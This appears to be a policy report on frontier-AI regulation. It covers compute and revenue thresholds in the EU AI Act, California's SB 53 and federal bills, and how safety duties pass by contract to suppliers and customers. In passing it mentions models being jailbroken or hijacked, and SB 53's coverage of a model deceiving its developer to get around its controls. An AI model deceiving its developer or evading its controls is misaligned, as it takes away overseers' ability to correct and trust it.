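Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies that the number grows by nearly 90 per cent a year between those dates. JD Supra notes that the projection depends on current trends continuing.

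Kumar and Manning (2025) made a separate forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern in earlier years. They expected the annual number of new models above each fixed threshold to rise every year.

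| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | June 2025 | More than 30 | – |
| Carnegie Endowment, citing outside analysts | October 2025 | – | A few |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast (90% interval) | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2030 | – | More than 200 |

The two forecasts agree fairly well. If the number of models above 10^26 grows steadily between Epoch AI's two figures, it would reach about 106 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The forecasts differ slightly in scope, because Epoch AI projects only notable models and Kumar and Manning forecast foundation models in general.

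It is harder to compare either with the actual number of models, because most developers don't publish their training compute. Growth from about three models in autumn 2025 to 30 at the start of 2027 would be a tenfold rise in fifteen months. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation still relied on the projection when it warned that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred.

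Whether growth in the number of covered models is a problem depends on why large models are dangerous. If a model that can help someone make a weapon is as dangerous in 2030 as it was in 2025, there is as much reason to cover two hundred such models as three. But if the main danger comes from abilities so new that software companies and health authorities haven't had time to prepare for them, older models matter less and the threshold should rise as the leading models grow.

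### Thresholds that follow the leaders

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a nearly constant 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives the training compute of the leading models as about 10^27 FLOP. On that figure, a relative threshold would now be 10^26 FLOP, the same as the state laws' threshold. If the largest run grew fourfold in a year, the relative threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

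A relative threshold keeps regulators' workload roughly constant but would be harder for developers to apply. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, and a rival could move the threshold halfway through the run. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by collecting compute figures in confidence and announcing a threshold once a year.

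The bigger drawback is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed would grow about elevenfold a year. A relative threshold therefore suits a law that aims to give early warning of new abilities, but it does little against a danger that persists after the ability has spread.

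Lawmakers could instead define the covered models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation observes that the AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the concept behind the EU's 10^25 figure changes as those models improve, even if the figure stays the same. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm and update it regularly. Anthropic now proposes a compute threshold of 10^25 but thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

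A capability threshold would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but the developer would learn whether the model was covered only after training it. If the required score stayed fixed, the number of covered models would also keep growing as the tested ability became common.

Capability tests can also miss differences in safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). A criminal could therefore find one model much easier to use than another with the same score on a test of hacking skill.

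### How the EU and California change their thresholds

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts under powers granted by an existing law. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Once the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without new legislation.

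The Commission can also correct individual cases without changing the threshold, by designating a model below 10^25 or accepting a developer's rebuttal for one above it. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. These powers make the exact threshold less important in Europe, although each case takes officials' time and the Commission may disagree with the developer about what the evidence shows.

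California came close to giving an official a similar power, but late amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's authority to adjust the law's definitions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Technology now only advises. It must recommend each year "whether and how to update" the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

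According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department must consider how early, simply and verifiably a developer's status can be determined, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The department could therefore cite the EU's 10^25 threshold as a reason to lower California's, or a federal law at 10^26 as a reason to keep it.

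Even a good recommendation would take effect slowly, because the legislature would have to pass a bill, and an ordinary California bill passed during 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall by almost two-thirds in a year. Requiring a bill does have advantages, since elected legislators decide which companies a law burdens and businesses get plenty of notice.

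The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a compromise for Congress that would also suit a state. The statute contains a general definition, and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update by regulation. The agency generally can only clarify the statute, not override it, so a statute that says "more than 10^26 operations" leaves it very little room to update the definition. It would have much more room if the statute used a broader phrase, such as "a model at the frontier of AI development".

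Ziosi and the Carnegie group describe an evidence dilemma: legislators who act too early risk locking in rules that don't work, but harm may occur while they wait for proof. The Carnegie group treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. SB 53's incident reports and risk summaries could supply some of the missing evidence, but mostly about developers that the current thresholds already cover, so the department would have to look elsewhere for evidence about models below 10^26.

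### The federal bills

Congress could replace all of the state thresholds. The first House draft, the Great American AI Act, matched California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of that draft, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the House referred it to two committees.

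The bill keeps the compute threshold but changes the test of company size. Every developer above 10^26 operations has basic duties. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets two higher tiers:

- large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development
- very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending

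Large developers would have to publish and follow a risk framework. Very large ones would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

A developer falls in the large tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so the period over which the bill counts the money matters. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, gives that period as the previous 36 months. Brill, the invented start-up with $20 million in annual revenue and $1.2 billion in annual research spending, would miss the large tier on one year's figures. Three such years would total $60 million in revenue and $3.6 billion in spending, which would be enough if the bill adds up the whole period.

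Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also resolves much of the accounting problem with spending tests by counting money paid for developing, training, fine-tuning, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. A developer that bought $2 billion of chips could not spread the cost over four years to stay below $1 billion. It could still dispute how much of the purchase was for development rather than serving customers.

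Restrepo says the Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds by rule. PolicyRisk's summary mentions only raising them, with a review at least every two years. If the department can only raise them, it could exempt ordinary models as compute grew cheaper, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal bill with a 10^26 threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would be little faster than passing an ordinary law, though an expert agency would write the first draft.

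| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute threshold | Check on that power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament or Council can object |
| California, SB 53 | Legislature | None beyond ordinary lawmaking; the Department of Technology advises yearly |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, by rule | May allow increases only |
| Energy Department bill | Secretary of Energy proposes | Congress must approve |

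### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The next day David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked its training-compute threshold of 10^25. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he argued that the threshold, about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer laboratories could absorb the cost.

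Sacks is right that the compute threshold alone would cover many companies. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Kumar and Manning expect at least 103 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

Anthropic's June framework covers a developer above 10^25 FLOP only if it also meets one of two size tests, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the leaked draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft follows the framework on this point, as Cimino's description implies, a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would have no duties under the draft until it met one of the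 size tests.

Sacks's objection is stronger as a claim about which companies the law would "eventually" cover. A company that sells AI software can pass $500 million in revenue within two years of launching a product. If it then trained its own model with more than 10^25 operations, it would be covered, even if the model was well behind the leading ones. If the law also counted the original training run toward a fine-tuner's total, adapting a large open-weight model might be enough. The law would then cover a good number of successful software companies, but not most of Silicon Valley.

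A model trained with a hundred times less compute also isn't necessarily a hundred times less capable. Kimi K3 probably falls between the two thresholds, yet by several measures it is only months behind the leading models. The reading of "frontier" that Sacks prefers would exclude some of the models that best support Newsom's old worry about smaller systems, while Anthropic's would include them if their developers were big enough.

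Anthropic's executives have answered the complaint about start-ups mainly by pointing to the size tests. In August, before the leak, chief executive Dario Amodei answered similar criticism by saying that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. He cited exemptions for companies below certain levels of revenue or spending, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED he found it hard to imagine a start-up meeting the company's proposed thresholds. WIRED noted that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Such a start-up might have few staff and little revenue, but it could hardly claim it lacked the money to comply.

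Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. A company wrongly covered by a disclosure law has to do some unnecessary paperwork, but a law with speed limits could hold back its research. Speed limits would therefore make the case for a precise threshold, or for a chance to rebut it, much stronger.

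AI safety advocates, on the other side of the debate, argued that the leaked draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised to change the part that overrides state law. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but he was discussing how much harm counts as catastrophic, a definition taken from California, and not the compute figure.

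Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (as the FRONTIER Act would) but would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Yet when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances, and its June framework calls for an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. If Congress overrode the state laws without assigning that review to an agency, California would no longer have a state threshold to revise through its yearly recommendations.

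## How duties pass by contract through the AI supply chain

A company that no frontier law covers can still take on safety duties by signing a contract. If Arden, the invented laboratory with $4 billion in revenue, hires a small firm to test its models, Arden can require security checks and fast incident reports as a condition of the work. Pass-through occurs when a legal duty, or something like it, spreads from a covered firm to an exempt one by contract or commercial demand. The EU AI Act requires some pass-through, under rules that mostly depend on how a customer uses an AI system. In the United States, nearly all of it is a company's own choice, and the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish mostly address concerns about data security and competition that predate the frontier laws.

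### Why a covered firm puts duties in a contract

To comply, a developer often needs information its own staff don't have. A consultant may be the first to notice a break-in, and a customer may be the first to see a model do something dangerous. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes how suppliers and the company that builds the final system each lack information the other has. Suppliers know about coming updates and newly found flaws in what they sell, while the builder knows how the parts interact. Some of these companies don't know who else is in the chain. A contract can require each side to share what it knows with the other by a set deadline.

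A contract can also shift the cost of a failure, but not the legal duty. If a supplier's mistake makes Arden miss a reporting deadline, California's Attorney General can still seek the penalty from Arden. Arden may then recover some of its loss from the supplier, if the contract allows it and the supplier has the money. A firm of 30 people often doesn't have enough to pay.

The third reason is the cost of negotiating. If tailoring security terms to each supplier takes a lawyer ten hours at $500 an hour, a company with 400 suppliers would spend $2 million. One form written for the riskiest supplier costs far less, and the low-risk suppliers sign it too. Ready-made forms make this easier. SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) offers standard wording on third-party suppliers, indemnities and grounds for suspension. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the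 public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public bodies, but Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends the clauses to private organisations too. Terms written for one kind of buyer can therefore appear in contracts that have little to do with the original risk.

### The tools

Two published documents contain examples of all the main tools. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, binds subcontractors that do consulting, support or similar work for OpenAI or on its behalf. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* binds businesses that buy access to its Claude models.

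| Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause | Obliges a party to impose the same duty on its own suppliers or customers | OpenAI's subcontractors must hold their own suppliers to safeguards at least as protective |
| Representation and warranty | States a fact whose falsity gives the other side a legal claim | OpenAI's subcontractors warrant that a federal order on foreign access to Americans' data does not restrict them |
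| Audit right | Lets one side inspect the other's records or premises | OpenAI can do so during the contract and for a year afterwards |
| Incident notice | Sets a deadline for reporting a problem | OpenAI's subcontractors have 24 hours |
| Indemnity | Makes one side pay for certain claims against the other | Anthropic's customers cover claims that arise from their breach of its usage policy |
| Use restriction | Limits what a buyer may do with the product | Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to train competing models |

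Warranties, inspection rights and indemnities work best together. A warranty that a supplier encrypts its data is more useful if the buyer can inspect the supplier's systems, and an indemnity gives the supplier a reason to honor the warranty.

Flow-down clauses carry a duty furthest, because they bind companies that never dealt with the firm that wrote the rule. OpenAI's measures also pass duties in the other direction, from customers to subcontractors. If OpenAI must follow a customer's policies, it sends them to its subcontractor, which must follow them too. A large bank could therefore set working rules for a 30-person consultancy it has never signed a contract with.

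### What EU law requires

Article 25 of the AI Act is the clearest case of a law requiring pass-through by contract. According to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

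Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, so neither the provider nor its supplier needs to have trained a large model or earned $500 million. For example, a company might sell software that ranks job applicants and buy the component that reads their CVs from a twelve-person firm. The software company is the provider and has the main duties. The twelve-person firm does not have to assess the whole system, but it must sign an agreement with the provider and supply what the provider needs. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

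None of this is compulsory yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, and Article 25 is in the third. A supplier that signs such an agreement before December 2027 does so by choice, although Schnurr notes that companies building on AI models are already asking their suppliers about these duties.

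Once the rule applies, the supplier will, in Schnurr's reading, have to answer a request only if the provider needs the information for a specific duty under the Act. A provider could ask the CV firm what tests it ran, how it checked its data for bias, and which kinds of document its component misreads, but it could not demand the firm's customer list. The two sides may decide how they will cooperate, but they can't waive the duty. Schnurr still sees a risk of "a flood of broad or speculative requests", which would be most expensive for a supplier with many customers, and wants official guidance on what a supplier may refuse.

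Longer chains cause a different problem because Article 25 mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system, and that provider may have no dealings with the model's developer or know who it is. For example, the software company might use a second company's chatbot that runs on a third company's model. An AI agent may also consult a search engine whose owner doesn't know that a high-risk system is involved.

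Schnurr would have each company contract only with its direct suppliers, who would then get information from their own suppliers. This is more practical than having the provider find and contract with every supplier, but it relies heavily on flow-down clauses, which could spread demands meant for hiring or medical software to ordinary digital services. To limit this, Schnurr proposes applying the duty only to suppliers with a direct contract about the high-risk system, and letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Both limits would suit large sellers of general-purpose tools, including Microsoft, which is among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

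The Act already allows a similar exclusion in a related case. A customer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original maker must help with documents and testing unless it has clearly specified that nobody may convert the system to high-risk use.

Article 53 of the AI Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties (European Commission, *Article 53*). This applies whether or not the finished system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks and its acceptable use policy. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code commit to providing this information, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*,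 and Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* gives the time limit for answering a request as 14 days. This commitment is useful to a small company that could not have negotiated it with OpenAI or Google.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and other details don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. On the earlier estimates, Kimi K3 is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so its developer would have to provide the documentation despite publishing the weights, unless it rebutted the presumption of systemic risk. The developer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well below the threshold, could use the exemption if its licence qualifies.

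### What SB 53 says about other firms

California's SB 53 has no counterpart to either article. It places all its duties on frontier developers, and the full text reproduced by AGORA does not tell them what to put in contracts with suppliers or customers. The law mentions outside companies mainly as evaluators, and a large developer must describe their role in its framework and transparency reports. A developer can have a model tested without first publishing a transparency report, because giving an evaluator access to the model does not count as deploying it.

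Pressure on suppliers comes instead from what a developer promises in its framework. Suppose Arden promises in its framework that everyone with access to its model weights will pass a background check. Arden could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise, so it needs its contractors to accept the checks. If the framework didn't cover contractors, Arden wouldn't have this reason to check them, so it controls how far its duties extend through what it chooses to promise.

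SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The final Act protects only employees, so a freelance tester who does the same safety work under contract has no protection under it, even if they know just as much about a model's dangers.

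California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects a testing company's staff against retaliation by their own employer. But it would not clearly stop a developer from ending the testing company's contract after one of those staff reported a danger. For a small firm with one or two big clients, losing a contract may be the more serious threat.

### Suppliers to developers

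OpenAI's professional-services terms give a good idea of what a small subcontractor may have to accept. Among other things, it must:

- name everyone who will work on a project at least 15 days before it starts, and report staff changes within 24 hours
- have outsiders attempt to break into its systems, and fix critical weaknesses within 15 days
- obtain an independent assessment of its security programme, such as a SOC 2 report
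- keep the people assigned to OpenAI off similar work for another AI laboratory, unless OpenAI agrees

Much of this costs about the same whether the subcontractor has 30 employees or 3,000. The last item is also harder for a small firm because a consultancy with three laboratories as clients might have to divide its 30 specialists into three separate teams of ten.

Only the date of these terms suggests a connection to SB 53. OpenAI last updated them nine months after Governor Newsom signed the bill. They refer to data-protection law and to the federal order on foreign access to Americans' data, but they do not mention catastrophic risk or any frontier AI law. The restriction on working for other laboratories most plausibly protects trade secrets.

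Other OpenAI documents apply to more suppliers. The *Supplier Security Measures* requires notice of an actual or suspected security incident within 48 hours, and the *Supplier DPA*, a data-processing agreement, makes those measures a minimum for suppliers that handle OpenAI's data. The *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated in October 2026, also covers subcontractors and the suppliers below them. OpenAI aligned the code with that of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group concerned with issues such as working conditions and the environment.

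One contract clause could work against the purpose of SB 53. It bars a professional-services subcontractor from telling a regulator about a security incident unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state but requires only the developer to do so. If somebody stole a model's weights and a person died as a result, a subcontractor that told the state without OpenAI's direction might therefore breach its contract. A court could well refuse to enforce the clause in such a case, but a small firm might not want to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

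Outside evaluators are the suppliers most closely connected to the frontier laws. In an article, the law firm ECJ advises developers to update their contracts with evaluators "to ensure audit access", and businesses that use frontier AI to review their audit rights. This advice is weak evidence that duties pass through contracts, because it doesn't show what companies have agreed to. ECJ also wrongly states in the article that SB 53 sets no penalty per violation.

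American frontier AI laws generally leave contracts to the companies. The main exception is Illinois, where large developers must commission yearly audits from 2028. The state's Act will set some terms of the audit contracts, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result.

SB 53 imposes no duties on data suppliers or cloud providers in those roles. A developer could still ask a data supplier to warrant where its material came from, or ask a cloud provider how it protects stored weights. The cloud provider is often the stronger party, so Brill, the invented start-up with $20 million in revenue, would probably have to accept its cloud provider's standard terms. Schnurr points out that in Europe, a company using a model through the cloud may be unable to see the logs it needs for its own compliance. From December 2027, Article 25 will give the provider of a high-risk system a legal basis for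 requesting those logs.

### Firms that buy access to a model

Small customers usually accept a developer's terms online. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must follow the company's usage policy, answer reasonable requests for information about its identity and its use of Claude, and promptly report a compromised account. It must also make sure its own users follow the rules, so the terms reach people who have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the usage policy. A suspension could matter more than any fine in SB 53 to a company whose only product runs on Claude.

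The terms also divide liability unevenly. Suppose a 30-person firm pays Anthropic $60,000 a year. If the firm breaks an ordinary term, its liability is capped at the $60,000 it paid over the previous twelve months. But if one of its users breaches the usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic over the breach, the firm must defend the claim and pay any judgment, with no limit. Anthropic's indemnity to its customers is also unlimited, but it covers only claims that their permitted use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property.

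OpenAI's customer terms are similar. The May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* makes a customer responsible for everything its users do and requires it to report unauthorised access promptly. A copy of the agreement published by the reseller Carahsoft bans training competing models and bypassing safety measures. No law requires customers to keep OpenAI's safety features on, but the *Service Terms* give them a financial reason to do so, because OpenAI's protection against copyright claims lapses if the customer disabled or ignored those features.

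Most of these clauses are older than the frontier laws.

| Clause | Whom it binds | Earliest version found | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no competing models | Customers | January 2024 | Competition |
| Anthropic: notice of a compromised account | Customers | January 2024 | Security |
| OpenAI: notice of unauthorised access | Customers | May 2025 | Security |
| OpenAI: 24-hour incident notice | Professional-services subcontractors | June 2026 | Data security |
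| OpenAI: supplier code | All suppliers and their suppliers | October 2026 | Working conditions and the environment |

The January 2024 entries come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), an earlier version of the current terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, lists 17 June 2025 as the effective date of the version recorded in its *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI issued a version of its customer agreement on 1 December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies of that agreement from two dates in May 2026 and found that only the heading had changed. The supplier documents are more recent, but the clause may be older than the latest update.

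The usage policies come closest to the subject of the frontier laws, since both companies ban using their models to develop weapons. Both had such bans before SB 53 passed, so the law can't have caused them. But the law may make the bans harder to drop, because a large developer that cites its usage policy as a safeguard in its framework must then follow that policy.

Anthropic normally gives customers 30 days' notice of new terms, but changes that respond to a new law or regulation take effect as soon as it posts them. If a state required developers to find out more about who uses their models, Anthropic could pass that requirement on to every small customer the day it posted the new terms.

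A small customer has little power to resist the terms. They state that courts should treat neither party as the drafter, which removes a common rule that an unclear clause counts against whoever wrote it. The customer's main protection is that it can leave at any time, but this helps only if a rival offers a suitable model on better terms. A clause in OpenAI's subcontractor terms about following a customer's own policies implies that large customers can negotiate. Published terms are therefore better evidence of what small customers sign than of what banks or governments sign. Firms that help to sell or install a model can be bound more tightly than ordinary customers. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* requires partners to follow Anthropic's policies in all their work under the programme.

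Open-weight models come with fewer contractual duties. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to follow an acceptable use policy and to pass on a copy of the licence with any model they build from it, a simple flow-down clause. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that mainly requires users to keep the copyright notice and gives them no warranty. Neither developer can suspend access for a firm that has already downloaded the weights. But nobody is obliged to warn the firm of a newly found flaw, and the EU's open-source exemption may leave it without documentation.

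Duties can also raise the prices small firms pay. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, warns in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* that rules for developers will make models more expensive to build and that developers could pass on the cost, but it gives no figures. For a disclosure law, the effect should be tiny. If Arden spread the $2 million annual cost assumed earlier evenly over $4 billion in sales, a customer paying $60,000 would pay an extra $30. Engine's concern about rules that make developers liable for what their users do is more serious, because a developer might respond by withdrawing a model or refusing risky customers.

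### How 15 days can become eight hours

In a hypothetical case, Everett, a firm with 30 employees, tests Arden's models for weaknesses. SB 53 gives Arden 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger, but sets no deadline for Everett.

Arden's time starts when Arden discovers the incident. Read literally, this means that a slow report from Everett would postpone Arden's deadline. But courts sometimes treat what a company's agent knows as known to the company, so Arden's lawyers might plan as if the time started when Everett first noticed something.

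They would then work backward from the shorter deadline. Arden might want six hours for its engineers to confirm the problem, six for lawyers and managers to decide what to report, and four in reserve. That leaves Everett eight hours. Because Everett can't always tell at first whether anybody's life is in danger, the contract applies the eight-hour limit to every incident, including ordinary ones for which Arden has 360 hours.

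| Source of the deadline | Who must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary incident | Frontier developer | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | Frontier developer | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's general supplier terms | Supplier | 48 hours |
| OpenAI's professional-services terms | Subcontractor | 24 hours |
| Everett's contract (invented) | Testing firm | 8 hours |

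The two OpenAI clauses show that notice periods of a day or two are normal for suppliers, but they cover a different kind of event from SB 53. A subcontractor must report any reasonably suspected unauthorised access to confidential data or to the systems involved, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 covers the theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, and it also covers some events that involve no break-in, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. A tester who saw a model do that would not necessarily have to report it under the OpenAI clauses.

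The notice periods don't fit SB 53 well either. If a subcontractor used its full 24 hours, and its knowledge counted as OpenAI's, OpenAI would have no time left to warn the authorities of a danger to life. The 48-hour clause requires the same details as data-protection laws, and its deadline falls within the 72 hours that EU data-protection law allows for reporting a breach.

The wording of the clause may matter to Everett as much as the number of hours. If the period starts when the incident happens, Everett needs somebody watching its systems all weekend. If it starts when Everett becomes aware of the incident, as in OpenAI's terms, an employee who spots a problem on Friday evening has to report it that night, but one who first sees it on Monday morning can still report it on time. Everett could also ask to report only confirmed incidents, or to keep the eight-hour limit for threats to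 life and have three days for everything else. Arden is more likely to agree if few other firms can do the same tests.

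## What customers, investors and insurers ask of small AI firms

In October 2025, soon after California enacted SB 53, the law firm Mintz told start-up founders in *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* that the Act probably didn't cover them but could still affect their business. Mintz predicted that the Act's core practices would appear in customers' procurement checklists, in warranties, and in investors' checks before a deal. It expected red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), security controls for model weights, and whistleblower protections to become normal even for companies far below the thresholds.

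Mintz sells advice to start-ups and their investors, so it benefits if they take the forecast seriously. It also hedged, writing mostly about what was "likely" to happen or "may" happen. It described the compute and revenue tests as alternatives. On that reading, Corwin, the invented supermarket chain, would be a regulated AI developer.

More than a year later, customers negotiate more AI terms with their suppliers than they did in 2024, and insurers have begun to ask about AI. That alone doesn't confirm the forecast, because most of the new terms are unrelated to what SB 53 covers. The law deals with risk frameworks, dangerous capabilities, stolen weights and safety incidents, while a typical new clause stops a vendor from training on its customer's data.

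### AI terms in software contracts

The most detailed figures come from the *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) by Common Paper, which publishes free standard contracts for buying and selling software. The report covers 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies. Because all the agreements start from the same templates, Common Paper can see what the parties kept, changed or removed. The shares below are for cloud service agreements, under which customers subscribe to online software, and each year ends in June.

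| Cloud service agreements that | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI | 38% | 47% | 53% |
| contain a negotiated change about AI | under 4% | – | 20% |
| forbid training AI on the customer's data | under 1% | 11% | 14% |
| contain a security policy | 37% | – | 34% |
| require the vendor to have insurance | 11% | – | 13% |
| allow unlimited liability for some claims | – | 1.1% | 10.2% |

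The 53 per cent figure overstates how often customers ask for AI terms. Common Paper's template already includes a clause on machine learning, so a contract can mention AI just because nobody deleted it. The 20 per cent figure is a better measure because it counts contracts in which someone changed the wording.

The bans on training grew fastest before SB 53 became law. They rose from under 1 per cent to 11 per cent in the year to June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed the Act, and by only three more points the following year. Customers wanted to protect their own data. Steve Hind of Lorikeet, which sells to regulated businesses, told Common Paper that his customers' lawyers used to ask only whether Lorikeet trains on their data, and now also ask where the data goes and what each company in the chain may keep.

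The share of contracts that contain a security policy fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to have risen if demands for SB 53-style security had spread widely. Among the contracts that have one, 91 per cent require only "reasonable efforts", a standard that takes the size of the business into account, so a vendor with twenty employees doesn't have to match Google's defences. Customers seem to want more detail, since the share of agreements that link to a separate security policy rose from 22 to 26 per cent in two years.

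Small firms also add AI terms to protect themselves. Common Paper found vendors writing that AI output may be wrong and that the customer controls how the AI behaves and is solely responsible for checking the results. Some of the growth in AI terms therefore comes from the small firms that the forecast treats as recipients of those terms.

Other datasets contain far fewer AI terms. The contract-software company Spellbook found the words "artificial intelligence" in 17.9 per cent of the online software agreements in its dataset, according to Lexpert's *Tariffs a significant concern in procurement agreements*. Eight per cent of agreements with independent contractors limited the contractor's use of AI, or dealt with confidentiality and who owned the output. Lexpert doesn't say how many contracts either percentage is based on. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026)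 searched more than 670 publicly filed agreements for technology services and development, and found that they rarely dealt with AI specifically.

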